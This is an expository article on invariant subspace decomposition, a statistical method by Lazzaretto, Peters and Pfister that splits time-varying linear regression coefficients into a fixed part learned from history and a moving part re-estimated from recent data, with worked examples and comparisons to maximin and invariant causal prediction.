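# Invariant subspace decomposition: the method of Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister for prediction when relationships change over time

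## The problem: predicting when the relation between variables changes

Invariant subspace decomposition (ISD) is a statistical method for predicting one quantity from several others when the relation between them changes over time. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2025) split that relation into a part that stays fixed, which they learn from a long history, and a part that changes, which they re-estimate from a few recent observations. They posted the paper, *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, on arXiv in April 2024 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. Margherita Lazzaretto and Niklas Pfister did most of their work on it while at the University of Copenhagen, and Jonas Peters is at ETH Zürich.

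Ordinary regression assumes that the data used to fit a model and the cases it will later predict come from the same distribution. When the relation between variables changes over time, an analyst can refit on recent data alone, or use all the data to look for a predictor that has worked throughout. The first option loses the information in the older data, while the second leaves out the part of the relation that changes. ISD is meant to reduce both losses.

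### The model and the two tasks

At each time t there are p predictors, collected in a vector X(t), and a response Y(t). The model is linear:

Y(t) = X(t)ᵀγ(0,t) + ε(t)

The noise ε(t) has mean zero whatever the values of the predictors. The vector γ(0,t) contains the p true coefficients at time t, which are unknown. If these coefficients never changed, this would be standard linear regression. The model also assumes that observations at different times are independent. In her doctoral thesis, *Exploiting invariance to learn under distribution shifts*, Lazzaretto (2026) acknowledges that this assumption can be too strong for systems that evolve in time.

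ISD allows the distribution of X and the coefficients γ(0,t) to change at the same time. Suppose an electricity supplier predicts a town's daily consumption from temperature, hours of daylight and a few similar measurements. An unusually cold January brings temperatures the supplier has rarely seen, which changes the distribution of X, but each degree of cold still adds the same amount of consumption. If households replace their gas boilers with heat pumps, each degree of cold adds more than it used to, so γ(0,t) has changed. A linear fit to earlier winters still predicts well in the cold January, but not after the heat pumps are installed. Correcting it then requires new consumption readings, because weather data alone contain no information about the new coefficients.

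To score a candidate coefficient vector β, Lazzaretto and colleagues use explained variance, the variance of the response minus the variance of the prediction error:

ΔVar(β) = Var(Y) − Var(Y − Xᵀβ)

Explained variance is zero for a constant prediction and negative for a prediction that does worse than a constant. Consider a single predictor with variance 1, a true coefficient g and a coefficient b in use. The explained variance is then 2bg − b². With b = 1, it equals 1 when g is 1, 0 when g is 0.5, and −3 when g is −1. The term b² is the variance of the prediction itself, and it is subtracted whether or not the prediction still tracks the response. Once the true coefficient falls below half of the one in use, a constant would do better.

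The supplier faces two tasks. On the first morning of a new tariff, it has years of records (the historical data) and a weather forecast, but no readings of consumption under the new prices. Predicting at a new time without any recent responses is the zero-shot task. Two weeks later, the supplier has about fifteen readings (the adaptation data), and using them to correct its predictions is the adaptation task. Those readings help only if the coefficients stay roughly constant over the two weeks and the day to be forecast.

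### Refitting on recent observations

The simplest way to adapt is to fit ordinary least squares (OLS) to the last m observations and slide this window forward as new responses arrive. Values of γ(0,t) from before the window do not affect the fit, but the fit is sensitive to noise. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) studies the excess error of a linear predictor, which is the expected squared difference between its prediction and the prediction from the true coefficients. If the coefficients may take any value, no estimator using m observations can guarantee an excess error below σ²p/m, where σ² is the noise variance.

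Lazzaretto and colleagues use this bound to motivate ISD. Their simulations have σ² = 0.64 and p = 10, and the shortest window has m = 15, so the bound is 0.64 × 10 / 15, or about 0.43. This is two-thirds of the noise variance, and it is in addition to the noise itself.

It also understates the error for windows this short. Mourtada derived a tighter lower bound, σ²p/(m − p + 1), which gives 1.07 for the same values. For normally distributed predictors, the excess error of OLS is exactly σ²p/(m − p − 1), which gives 1.6, two and a half times the noise variance. With centered predictors, the expected explained variance of a refitted model is the variance of the true signal Xᵀγ minus this excess error. So with fifteen observations and ten coefficients, refitting beats a constant prediction only if the signal's variance is above 1.6. The same formula gives 6.4 at m = 12 and only 0.07 at m =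 100, but the longer window requires the coefficients to stay constant for a hundred observations.

A different estimator would not avoid this problem, because Mourtada proved that OLS already attains the lowest possible worst-case error for every distribution of predictors for which that error is finite. Information from outside the window about the coefficients can help. Since p is in the numerator, the most valuable information would be the kind that leaves fewer coefficients to estimate from the recent data.

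Varying-coefficient models, a standard tool since the 1990s, assume that each coefficient changes smoothly over time and estimate it by averaging over neighboring observations. State-space models with filtering do something similar as the data arrive. This approach uses the recent past but gives observations from years ago almost no weight, and it helps little just after an abrupt change, such as the introduction of a new tariff. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, add that these models can require a great deal of computation and often return more information than the user wanted.

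In another version, the semi-varying-coefficient model, the analyst specifies in advance which coefficients are constant and lets the others change over time. The constant coefficients can then be estimated from the whole history, which is close to the idea of ISD. But the analyst has to know which coefficients are constant, and can specify this only for individual predictors. If the coefficients of temperature and daylight both change while some weighted sum of the two coefficients stays constant, there is no constant coefficient to specify. ISD looks for such constant combinations in the data.

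### Predictors that never change

At the other extreme, the analyst uses the whole history and keeps only what has been stable in it. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a method for this, called invariant causal prediction. The analyst starts with data grouped into environments, which may be experimental conditions, places or periods, and looks for a subset of predictors given which the response has the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a subset, provided that nothing intervenes on Y itself. For instance, temperature affects consumption, and consumption heats the town's transformers. New transformers would change the relation between their heat and consumption, but not the effect of temperature on consumption.

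The procedure tests every subset of predictors, discards those for which a test rejects invariance, and returns only the predictors that all remaining subsets share. If the tests have error level α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every predictor it returns belongs to the true invariant set. However, it may return no predictors at all. For example, if {temperature} and {daylight} both remain, they have no predictor in common, so the procedure returns the empty set. This nearly always happens when the data come from a single environment. The search also takes a lot of computation, since ten predictors already have 1,024 subsets.

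This caution suits discovering causes, which was the aim, better than it suits prediction. Lazzaretto describes later work by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues that adapts the idea to prediction by taking the largest invariant subset. But the supplier has a more basic problem, because the heat pumps changed how temperature affects consumption, and the method assumes no such intervention on Y. The direct causes no longer form an invariant subset, and there may be no other invariant subset.

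Meinshausen and Bühlmann accept that the coefficients vary and ask for the best single compromise. Their maximin effect is the fixed coefficient vector with the highest explained variance at the worst of the observed times:

β(maximin) = the β that maximizes min over t of ΔVar_t(β)

They illustrate it with two independent predictors of variance 1. The first has a coefficient that is always 1, and the second has a coefficient η that ranges evenly from −4 to 6. A pooled fit, meaning one regression on all the data, gives the average coefficients, (1, 1). Its explained variance is 2η, which ranges from −8 to 12 with a mean of 2. The maximin effect is (1, 0), and its explained variance is always 1. That is half the pooled fit's average, but the maximin effect never predicts worse than using no predictors.

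The same authors tried both the pooled fit and the maximin fit on market data, predicting the next minute's movement of the euro–dollar rate from the last five minutes of twelve futures prices. This takes 60 coefficients, and there were more than half a million training observations, so overfitting in the usual sense should hardly arise. But the pooled fit did very well early in the training period, then less well, and much worse on later data. The maximin fit, which was chosen to perform as well as possible on the worst of three consecutive blocks, did about as well on the later data as on the training data.

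A theorem in the same paper shows the drawback of this approach. The maximin effect is the point nearest the origin in the smallest convex region containing the coefficient vectors of all the observed times. Distance is measured through the covariance of the predictors, which this theory assumes is constant over time. If the region contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero and the best guaranteed prediction is a constant. A predictor whose effect changes sign can therefore easily drop out, however strong that effect is at any given moment. The guarantee also covers only coefficient vectors within the region. In the example above, if the steady coefficient fell from 1 to 0.4 at some future time, the maximin effect would score 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. Lazzaretto and colleagues also point out that the maximin effect gives no starting point for adapting to new data.

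### Whether invariance is worth the price

On real datasets, using only causal features has often seemed to lose too much accuracy. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt trained models in some domains and tested them in others, on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research to identify the features that almost certainly cause the outcome. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were more accurate in the new domains than models with only the causal ones, up to error bars. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the majority class. They also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found any causes in only one.

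Besides comparing sets of features, Nastl and Hardt tested methods that try to learn something invariant from the data, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. One such method is invariant risk minimization, which seeks a representation of the predictors for which the same model is best in every domain. These methods did not improve on standard models trained on a broader set of plausible causes in any of the eight tasks, and those standard models did no better than models trained on all the features. Still, Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory. In their synthetic experiments, as in earlier work, causal features gave better predictions only after a strong shift, and the two researchers doubt that common tabular datasets contain such shifts.

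Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps. They found that many of the features labeled causal, such as place of birth and race in the task of predicting income, were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. For many of the other features, that relation hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were interfering, and in both cases the test of invariance was not a fair one. This defends the theory well but is less helpful to anyone who has to choose features. Nastl and Hardt had also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and outside one unusual dataset none of them clearly beat the full set.

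Machlanski and colleagues then built a case where the causal model does predict better. A response depends on a causal feature x and on a group of features r, treated as non-causal, whose effect they multiply by a factor s. They train with s = 1. The model with all features predicts better when they test with s = 1, and the model with x alone predicts better when they flip the sign to s = −1. If x and r are independent, using the old effect of r adds an error proportional to (1 − s)², while ignoring r adds one proportional to s², with the same constant. Ignoring r therefore improves predictions only when s is below one half, that is, when the unstable relation has lost more than half of its strength. This is the same threshold at which explained variance turned negative for a single predictor. Many real shifts are probably milder than that.

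Lazzaretto accepts that a pooled predictor often does better on average, and writes that it may be preferable when shifts are mild. In her view, the purpose of invariant prediction is to stay safe when shifts may be severe and there are no data from the new situation. That is a fair answer for the zero-shot task, but it is much weaker once some recent responses exist, because the analyst no longer has to rely only on the worst case.

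Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied how much a few such responses can help in linear regression. In their setup, an analyst fits a predictor on plentiful old data for each of several candidate feature subsets, then uses a small sample from the new situation to choose among them. The choice is reliable only if the best candidate beats the others by a margin of roughly log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates and n is the size of the new sample. Below that margin, no algorithm can choose reliably, even with unlimited old data. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so here too invariance helps mainly when much has changed. But choosing from a list helps only if the list contains a good predictor for the new situation. When γ(0,t) has moved to values not seen in the history, every candidate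 is missing the part that moved, and the analyst has to estimate that part from new data.

Lazzaretto concludes that a method should meet three requirements. It should find what is invariant even when the distribution of X and its relation to Y both change, without needing a stable causal mechanism or an invariant subset of predictors. It should have a worst-case guarantee. And it should adapt efficiently when a little information about the new situation becomes available after training. She judges that earlier methods meet these requirements only in part or not all at once. She wrote the list two years after ISD first appeared, so it is better read as a description of the method's aims than as a neutral test.

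## The decomposition: what stays fixed and what moves

ISD splits the conditional mean of Y given X, which in the model is the linear function Xᵀγ(0,t). Lazzaretto and colleagues describe it more broadly in their abstract, as splitting the conditional distribution. The noise around the mean may grow or shrink over time, and ISD does not look for a stable part in it. The electricity supplier could use ISD to forecast consumption, but would need another method to estimate the forecast's likely error.

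### Time-invariant parameters

Suppose the supplier has to commit to one coefficient vector β for all times. The response is the sum of the prediction Xᵀβ and the error Y − Xᵀβ, so its variance has three terms:

Var(Y) = Var(Y − Xᵀβ) + 2 Cov(Y − Xᵀβ, Xᵀβ) + Var(Xᵀβ)

Subtracting the variance of the error from both sides gives the explained variance:

ΔVar(β) = 2 Cov(Y − Xᵀβ, Xᵀβ) + Var(Xᵀβ)

The last term is never negative, so a prediction can do worse than a constant only if its error is negatively correlated with the prediction itself. Lazzaretto and colleagues call β time-invariant if the covariance is zero at every time:

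Cov(Y(t) − X(t)ᵀβ, X(t)ᵀβ) = 0 for all t

The explained variance of such a β is Var(X(t)ᵀβ), which still depends on the variability of the predictors but no longer on γ(0,t). A time-invariant forecast of consumption would explain less variance in a month of steady weather than in a month of changeable weather, but it would do at least as well as a constant forecast in both.

This condition is stricter than necessary for safe prediction. A positive covariance only means that the prediction is too small in scale, and even a slightly negative one leaves the explained variance above zero. The zero vector always meets the condition. With a single predictor, a nonzero coefficient meets it only if the true coefficient has that value at all times.

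With several predictors, a constant coefficient is not enough. An example is Y = X1 + dX2 + ε, where both predictors have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and only d changes. The obvious fixed predictor keeps the coefficient 1 on X1 and ignores X2. Its error is dX2 + ε, which has covariance 0.5d with X1, so its explained variance is 1 + d. Once d falls below −1, predicting a constant would do better, even though the coefficient on X1 is right. This is because X2 tends to be high when X1 is high, and with d negative, the term dX2 then lowers the response. If the two predictors were uncorrelated, the explained variance would be 1 for every value of d.

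Correlation also biases estimation. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 + 0.5d, which changes with d even though the true coefficient of X1 does not. In *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, which applies ISD to sequential decisions whose rewards change over time, Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026) point out that zero correlation removes this bias, so an analyst can fit either the fixed part or the moving part while ignoring the other.

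### Building the two subspaces

Predictors are usually correlated with each other, but weighted combinations of them can be uncorrelated. Each combination corresponds to a direction in the p-dimensional space of predictors. ISD divides this space into blocks, which are subspaces at right angles to each other that together span the whole space. The covariance matrix of X(t) may change over time, but the blocks stay the same, and the projections of X(t) onto different blocks must be uncorrelated at every time in the history. At least one such division always exists, because a single block containing the whole space meets these conditions.

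ISD uses a division with as many blocks as possible. It finds this division by joint block diagonalization, a search for one rotation that gives all the covariance matrices the same pattern of separate blocks. It then regresses Y on each block at each time. Blocks whose best coefficients stay the same throughout make up the invariant subspace, and the others make up the residual subspace.

The division has to be fine because each block goes as a whole into either the invariant or the residual subspace. If the coefficients change along one direction of a ten-dimensional block and stay constant along the other nine, all ten directions go into the residual subspace. Even the finest blocks can combine a constant coefficient with a changing one. When the covariance matrix never changes, the finest blocks are its principal components, which in the example with X1 and X2 are the directions of X1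 + X2 and X1 − X2. The true coefficients along them are proportional to 1 + d and 1 − d. Both change, so the invariant subspace contains only the zero vector, although the coefficient of X1 is constant.

Theorem 1 of Lazzaretto and colleagues gives the decomposition itself. If the split continues to hold at future times, then at every time

γ(0,t) = β(inv) + δ(res,t)

The invariant component β(inv) is the vector in the invariant subspace with the highest explained variance on average over the history. The residual component δ(res,t) is the vector in the residual subspace with the highest explained variance at time t alone.

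The proof is short. Take any vector b in the invariant subspace and any vector r in the residual subspace. Their predictions Xᵀb and Xᵀr are uncorrelated, so the explained variance of the two together is a sum:

ΔVar_t(b + r) = ΔVar_t(b) + ΔVar_t(r)

The vector that maximizes the left side is γ(0,t), and the analyst can find it by maximizing the two terms on the right separately. By construction, the best b is the same at every time, so it also maximizes the average and can be estimated from the whole history. Only r has to be estimated from recent data. In the simulations of Lazzaretto and colleagues, ten predictors split into seven invariant and three residual dimensions, so the analyst estimates three coefficients from the adaptation data instead of ten. The residual component may change arbitrarily fast in the historical data, because it has to stay roughly constant only in the adaptation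 data.

### A rotated example

The running example in the paper has two predictors. Over a history of n observations, the true coefficients are

γ(0,t) = (1.5√3 + 1 − √3·t/n, t/n − 1.5 + √3)

The first coefficient falls from about 3.60 to 1.87, and the second rises from about 0.23 to 1.23. The covariance matrix of the predictors changes at every time as well, but its principal directions do not. They are the original axes after a clockwise rotation by 30 degrees:

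u1 = (√3/2, −1/2) and u2 = (1/2, √3/2)

Along these directions the predictors are always uncorrelated. Their variances, σ1(t) and σ2(t), vary independently between 0 and 1. Multiplying γ(0,t) by each direction gives its coordinates in the rotated axes:

- along u1: 3 − 2t/n
- along u2: 2

The direction u2 therefore spans the invariant subspace, and β(inv) is 2u2, or (1, √3). The residual component is (3 − 2t/n)u1. The decomposition replaces two changing coefficients with one, the multiplier of u1, which falls from 3 to 1.

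The invariant component explains variance 4σ2(t), which is 2 on average. The residual component adds (3 − 2t/n)²σ1(t), or about 2.17 on average over the history. A fixed predictor built from β(inv) would capture slightly less than half of the variance that the true coefficients explain. After the history ends, Lazzaretto and colleagues let the moving coordinate continue from 1 down to about −1.5, outside its earlier range and with the opposite sign. The coordinate along u2 stays at 2, so β(inv) still explains 4σ2(t).

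Neither predictor has a stable coefficient in this example. Dropping one does not help, because the other's coefficient then also depends on the changing covariance. Invariant causal prediction would therefore find no stable subset of predictors. ISD does not need one, because its subspaces can be spanned by linear combinations of the original predictors.

However, β(inv) does not have the meaning of a causal coefficient. Peters and colleagues start from the observation that a causal model generally predicts as well after an intervention on the predictors as before. The invariant component has no comparable property for a single predictor. In the example, its first entry is 1, but even if the linear model were causal, raising X1 by one unit and holding X2 fixed would change the expected response by 3.60 at the start of the history and by 1.87 at the end, and never by 1. Lazzaretto describes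 β(inv) as a stable predictive parameter without a straightforward causal interpretation. She places the invariant part of ISD midway between causal approaches and those based on invariant risk minimization. It fits the form of invariant risk minimization if the representation is the projection onto the invariant subspace, because β(inv) is then the best linear predictor from that representation at every time.

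### Whether the split is unique

Several divisions may have the maximum number of blocks, and they can lead to different invariant subspaces. Lazzaretto and colleagues give an example with three uncorrelated predictors whose variances are (2, 2, 1) at some times and (3, 3, 2) at others. The true coefficients are (1, t, 1). If the blocks are the three original axes, the first and third have constant coefficients, and β(inv) is (1, 0, 1).

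However, the first two predictors always have equal variances. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees therefore changes neither covariance matrix, and the rotated axes divide the space just as finely. The coefficients along them are proportional to 1 − t and 1 + t, so both change with t. Only the third axis is now invariant, and β(inv) is (0, 0, 1). When the variances are (2, 2, 1), the β(inv) from the original axes explains a variance of 3, while the one from the rotated axes explains 1.

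Assumption 1 excludes such cases by requiring every finest division to give the same invariant subspace. It holds if, at least at one time, no two principal directions of the predictors have the same variance. Lazzaretto and colleagues call the assumption mild, which seems right for exact ties between variances, since measured data hardly ever contain them.

In their 2026 paper, Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister define the invariant subspace as the largest one for which the split works, which selects (1, 0, 1). This definition also removes the ambiguity in general. It makes the residual subspace the smallest subspace that contains every change in γ(0,t) and is uncorrelated with the directions orthogonal to it. There is only one such smallest subspace, because if two subspaces have these properties, so does their intersection. But the two sets of axes fit the covariance matrices equally well,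 so a procedure that computes the blocks from those matrices alone may still return the worse set.

### Whether the split will last

Assumption 2 carries more of the weight. It requires that at all future times the projections onto the two subspaces remain uncorrelated, and that the best coefficients in the invariant subspace remain the same. (Smaller blocks within one subspace may become correlated with each other without doing any harm.)

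Either requirement can fail on its own. If the coordinate along u2 in the rotated example fell from 2 to below 1, β(inv) would predict worse than a constant. A new correlation can have the same effect even if that coordinate stays at 2. Suppose the projections onto u1 and u2 each have variance 0.5, and their correlation changes from 0 to 0.5. The explained variance of β(inv) is then 2 + g, where g is the moving coordinate, and it is negative when g is below −2.

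Past data cannot verify this assumption because, as Lazzaretto acknowledges, it concerns a distribution from which nobody has a sample yet. A varied history makes it more plausible, because a direction that stayed stable through many different changes is more likely to stay stable through the next one. But the next change may be of a new kind. If the supplier's records cover five tariff changes but no heat pumps, ISD may find combinations of temperature and daylight whose effect no tariff ever altered, and heat pumps may alter those effects. If the history contains no changes, every block counts as invariant, β(inv) is the pooled fit, and Assumption 2 amounts to assuming that the coefficients will never change.

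Causal invariance also depends on an untestable assumption, but there is a reason for it, because the mechanism that produces Y from its causes need not change when something else changes those causes. For an invariant subspace, the analyst usually knows only that it has been invariant so far.

### Subspaces that are not at right angles

Zero correlation is essential to the decomposition, but right angles between the subspaces are partly a convenience. Lazzaretto writes that they make the decomposition easy to interpret and the subspaces convenient to estimate, but are probably not the only meaningful way to separate what is stable from what changes. In an appendix to the 2025 paper, she and her coauthors show that a similar decomposition holds without right angles.

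The equation Y = X1 + dX2 + ε shows what this can gain. Define W = X1 − 0.5X2, which is the part of X1 that X2 does not predict. It is uncorrelated with X2, and substituting it into the equation gives

Y = W + (d + 0.5)X2 + ε

The coefficient of W is always 1, so the vector (1, −0.5) is time-invariant and explains Var(W) = 0.75 for any d. The orthogonal version of ISD gave no invariant part here because (1, −0.5) is not orthogonal to (0, 1), the direction in which the coefficients change. The new split still holds if the variances of X1 and X2 change, as long as the slope from regressing X1 on X2 stays at 0.5.

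According to Lazzaretto and colleagues, dropping the orthogonality requirement never makes the invariant subspace smaller and can make it larger. Their main theorems, however, are all about the orthogonal version. They prove that its β(inv) is the most predictive of all time-invariant parameters, provided that all such parameters lie in the invariant subspace. In the example, the vector (1, −0.5) is time-invariant but lies outside that subspace. It explains 0.75, while the orthogonal β(inv) is zero and explains nothing. An analyst using the orthogonal version on such data would have to predict a constant in the zero-shot task and refit the whole model in the adaptation task.

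### The worst case, and the comparison with maximin

Theorem 2 justifies using β(inv) for zero-shot prediction. Suppose both assumptions hold and the true coefficients can be β(inv) plus any vector from the residual subspace. Then β(inv) has the highest worst-case explained variance of any fixed coefficient vector.

If a predictor has a nonzero part r in the residual subspace, the adversary can set the true residual component to −kr. The predictor's residual part then contributes −(2k + 1)Var(Xᵀr) to the explained variance, so the adversary can make the predictor arbitrarily bad by increasing k. The adversary's choice does not affect predictors confined to the invariant subspace, and β(inv) is the best of those. The theorem does not guarantee any particular level of accuracy, however. In the rotated example, if σ2(t) dropped to 0.01, β(inv) would explain a variance of only 0.04.

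The maximin effect protects against a narrower set of possibilities, only the coefficient vectors seen in the history and mixtures of them. In the rotated example, let both variances be 0.5 at all times. The observed coefficients run from (3, 2) to (1, 2) in the rotated axes. The maximin effect is the nearest of these points to the origin, (1, 2), whereas β(inv) is (0, 2). If g is the moving coordinate, the explained variance is 1.5 + g for the maximin effect and 2 for β(inv). Over the observed range, from g = 3 down to g = 1, the maximin effect is better, with values from 4.5 down to 2.5. The two are equal at g = 0.5, below which β(inv) is better, and below g = −1.5 the maximin effect does worse than a constant.

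If the covariance of X is constant, the maximin effect explains at least as much variance as β(inv) at every observed time. All the observed coefficient vectors have the same invariant part, so the maximin effect is β(inv) plus a residual part. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that its predictions are never negatively correlated with their own errors at the observed times. It therefore explains at least the variance of its own prediction, which is at least the variance of Xᵀβ(inv). The maximin effect equals β(inv) when the observed residual parts surround zero, as in the earlier example where one coefficient was always 1 and the other ranged from −4 to 6.

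An analyst thus has good reason to prefer the maximin effect if they expect the coefficients to stay within their historical range, and reason to prefer β(inv) if they expect the coefficients to leave it. But this ordering within the observed range depends on constant covariance, which ISD does not assume. Suppose the invariant coordinate is 2 and the history has two regimes. In the first, the moving coordinate is 1 and the variance along the invariant direction is 0.1. In the second, these values are −1 and 10. The variance along the residual direction is 1 in both. The first regime is the worst case, so the maximin effect is again (1, 2). Its explained variance in that regime is 1.4, compared with 0.4 for β(inv), but in the second regime it is 37, compared with 40 for β(inv).

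## Estimating the decomposition from data

The theory so far assumes that the covariance matrix of the predictors and the true coefficients are known at every time. In practice, an analyst has one observation per time and must estimate both. In the procedure of Lazzaretto and colleagues, the analyst uses the historical data to find the blocks and decide which are invariant, then estimates the invariant and residual components with two ordinary regressions.

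### Finding the blocks

A single observation is not enough to estimate a covariance matrix, so the analyst divides the history into K windows, which may overlap, and computes a sample covariance matrix in each. The main simulation uses 25 windows that each cover an eighth of the history, so an observation falls into about three of them. With ten predictors and a history of 500 observations, each of these windows has about 62 observations for estimating the 55 distinct entries of its matrix. Shorter windows follow changes more closely but give noisier matrices.

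The analyst then looks for one set of directions in which all K matrices are as close to diagonal as possible. Lazzaretto and colleagues use uwedge, an existing algorithm by Tichavský and Yeredor. If a true block has several dimensions, no fixed set of directions removes all the correlation inside it, so the remaining correlations show which directions belong to the same block. Other algorithms look for blocks in noisy matrices directly, but they require the number of blocks in advance.

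To form the blocks, the analyst notes the largest absolute covariance of each pair of directions in any window, and treats values below a threshold τ as zero. Directions that are still linked, directly or through other directions, form a block. The best τ minimizes

(average covariance left between blocks) + ν × (matrix entries inside blocks) / p²

Here ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, averaged over the windows. Without the penalty, a single block would always score best, because there is no covariance outside it. With ten predictors, the penalty is ν for a single block, 0.3ν for blocks of sizes 2, 4, 3 and 1, and 0.1ν for ten separate directions. The four blocks score better than the single block if the average covariance between them is below 0.7ν. They score better than the ten separate directions if splitting them up would raise that average by more than 0.2ν.

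### Deciding which blocks are invariant

In each window, the analyst fits OLS with all the predictors and then averages the K coefficient vectors, giving more weight to the more precise ones. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a plain average.) Projecting this average onto block j gives a fixed coefficient vector b(j). The analyst then computes the correlation between its errors and its predictions in each window k:

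c(j,k) = Corr(Y − Xᵀb(j), Xᵀb(j)) in window k

Block j counts as invariant if the mean absolute correlation is at most a threshold λ:

(1/K) Σₖ |c(j,k)| ≤ λ

This is the sample version of the condition for a time-invariant parameter, with correlation in place of covariance. Lazzaretto and colleagues use correlation so that values are comparable across experiments. It also helps when a coefficient alternates between 1 and −1. The average coefficient is then close to zero, so the prediction hardly varies and its covariance with the error is close to zero in every window. The correlation does not depend on the scale of the prediction, so it remains large and shows that the coefficient changes.

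Even an invariant block has some correlation by chance. In a window of w observations, the mean absolute value of this correlation is roughly 0.8/√w, which is 0.10 for 62 observations and 0.03 for 750, so no single λ suits every dataset.

### The two regressions

Let the columns of U(inv) and U(res) be the estimated invariant and residual directions. If X and Y now contain the whole history, with one row per observation, regressing Y on the invariant directions gives

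β̂(inv) = U(inv) [U(inv)ᵀXᵀX U(inv)]⁻¹ U(inv)ᵀXᵀY

The m recent observations, X(ad) and Y(ad), are for the residual component. The analyst subtracts the invariant prediction from the recent responses and regresses what is left on the residual directions:

δ̂(res,t) = U(res) [U(res)ᵀX(ad)ᵀX(ad) U(res)]⁻¹ U(res)ᵀX(ad)ᵀ(Y(ad) − X(ad)β̂(inv))

The estimate of γ(0,t) is the sum β̂(inv) + δ̂(res,t). Recent observations could also improve β̂(inv), but Lazzaretto and colleagues don't use them for this because repeated updates take computation and add little accuracy when the history is long. An intercept can go into either regression. If the electricity supplier's base consumption drifts, the intercept belongs in the second regression, which then has one more coefficient to estimate from the recent data.

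### Choosing the threshold

The candidates for λ are zero and each block's mean absolute correlation. Four blocks therefore give five candidates, which put between zero and four blocks in the invariant subspace. At λ = 0, the subspace contains practically no blocks, and ISD reduces to OLS on the recent data alone. At the largest candidate, the subspace contains every block, and ISD reduces to a pooled fit that never adapts.

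Lazzaretto and colleagues choose among the candidates by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the history into ten consecutive stretches, leave one out, and estimate β(inv) from the other nine. In the stretch left out, they fit the residual component to 2p consecutive observations, predict the next one, and move forward one observation. The score is the average explained variance of these predictions. They then choose the smallest λ whose score is within one standard error of the best. For example, if three invariant blocks score 1.32 with a standard error of 0.05, and two score 1.29, they would select two.

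The rule is cautious because one of the two possible mistakes can do more harm than the other. In their 2026 paper on sequential decisions, Lazzaretto and colleagues explain that treating a fixed direction as moving only gives up some of the method's benefit. If a moving direction is treated as fixed, the method uses the historical average of its coefficient, and the loss grows with the distance between that average and the current coefficient.

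The OLS formula for normally distributed predictors shows how much these mistakes add to the expected error. With noise variance 0.64 and fifteen recent observations, estimating three residual coefficients adds 0.17, and estimating four adds 0.26. Wrongly calling one fixed direction moving therefore adds about 0.08, and less as more recent data arrive. If a direction with variance 1 is wrongly called fixed and its coefficient is now 1 away from the historical average, the mistake adds at least 1, however many recent observations there are. But if the coefficient is less than about 0.29 from that average, treating the moving direction as fixed gives better predictions. Cross-validation can take this into account because it scores predictions.

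However, it does so for adaptation with 2p observations. An analyst who expects fewer observations might do better with a larger λ. There is reason to be stricter for zero-shot prediction, where the analyst has no data with which to correct a mistake.

### What has to change slowly

Lazzaretto and colleagues require the covariance matrix of the predictors to be roughly constant within each window. Moderate violations should do little harm to the blocks, because an average of matrices with the same block pattern also has that pattern. In their main simulation, the covariances change ten times over the history, so each constant period is shorter than a window, and the procedure still works with enough data. Changes in the means of the predictors are more of a problem. In a window that runs from September to December, temperature and daylight both fall, so they are correlated even if their daily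 deviations from the trend are not.

The residual coefficients have to be roughly constant only in the adaptation data. To test the estimator on a history with jumps, Lazzaretto and colleagues drew new values for the three moving coefficients at every time point, from intervals of width 1 whose centers changed 20 times over the history. The error of β̂(inv) still approached zero as the history grew. With enough data, β̂(inv) also had positive explained variance on test data where the moving coefficients had left their earlier range.

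This works because jumps within a window act like extra noise in that window's regression, while the invariant coefficients stay the same. But in this experiment the centers around which the coefficients jumped also moved, so the average coefficients differed between windows. If the centers had stayed constant, the averages would have been about the same in every window, and the test would have classified those directions as invariant. This estimator can therefore detect fast changes only if they also change the window averages.

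### How much history the procedure needs

The main recovery experiment has ten predictors and a randomly rotated division into blocks of sizes 2, 4, 3 and 1. The blocks of sizes 4 and 3 form the seven-dimensional invariant subspace, in which every coefficient is 0.2. Lazzaretto and colleagues ran the procedure 20 times at each history length (500, 1,000, 2,500, 4,000 and 6,000 observations). The squared distance between β̂(inv) and β(inv) approached zero as the history grew.

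For comparison, an estimate of zero would have an error of 0.28, the squared length of β(inv) (7 × 0.2²). If the analyst knew the seven directions and each had variance 1, noise would add an expected error of only about 0.64 × 7/500, or 0.009, even with the shortest history. The hard part is finding the directions, and Lazzaretto and colleagues call the estimation of the subspaces the method's main limitation, because both finding the blocks and selecting the invariant ones are sensitive to noise. They set up both steps to avoid finding too many blocks or invariant dimensions on average, but say that this is hard to achieve with a short history.

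The supplier would need more than sixteen years to collect 6,000 daily observations. It could collect that many hourly readings in under a year, but consecutive hours are far from independent, and a single year may contain few of the changes that ISD needs.

### Errors in the estimated subspaces

Even when every block has the right label, the estimated directions are slightly off, so the part treated as fixed contains a little of the moving part. In the rotated example, if the estimated invariant direction leans 5 degrees from u2 toward u1, the coefficient along it falls from 2.25 to 2.08 over the history instead of staying at 2. It falls further, to 1.86, when the moving coordinate later reaches −1.5.

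Directions with nearly equal variances are especially hard to separate. If two uncorrelated directions have variances 1.1 and 1, a typical chance covariance between them in a window of 750 observations rotates the estimated axes by about 19 degrees. If the variances are 2 and 1, the rotation is about 3 degrees. Combining many windows reduces this error, particularly if the variances differ clearly in some of them. The uniqueness assumption rules out only exact ties, so it can hold even when near ties make the estimate poor.

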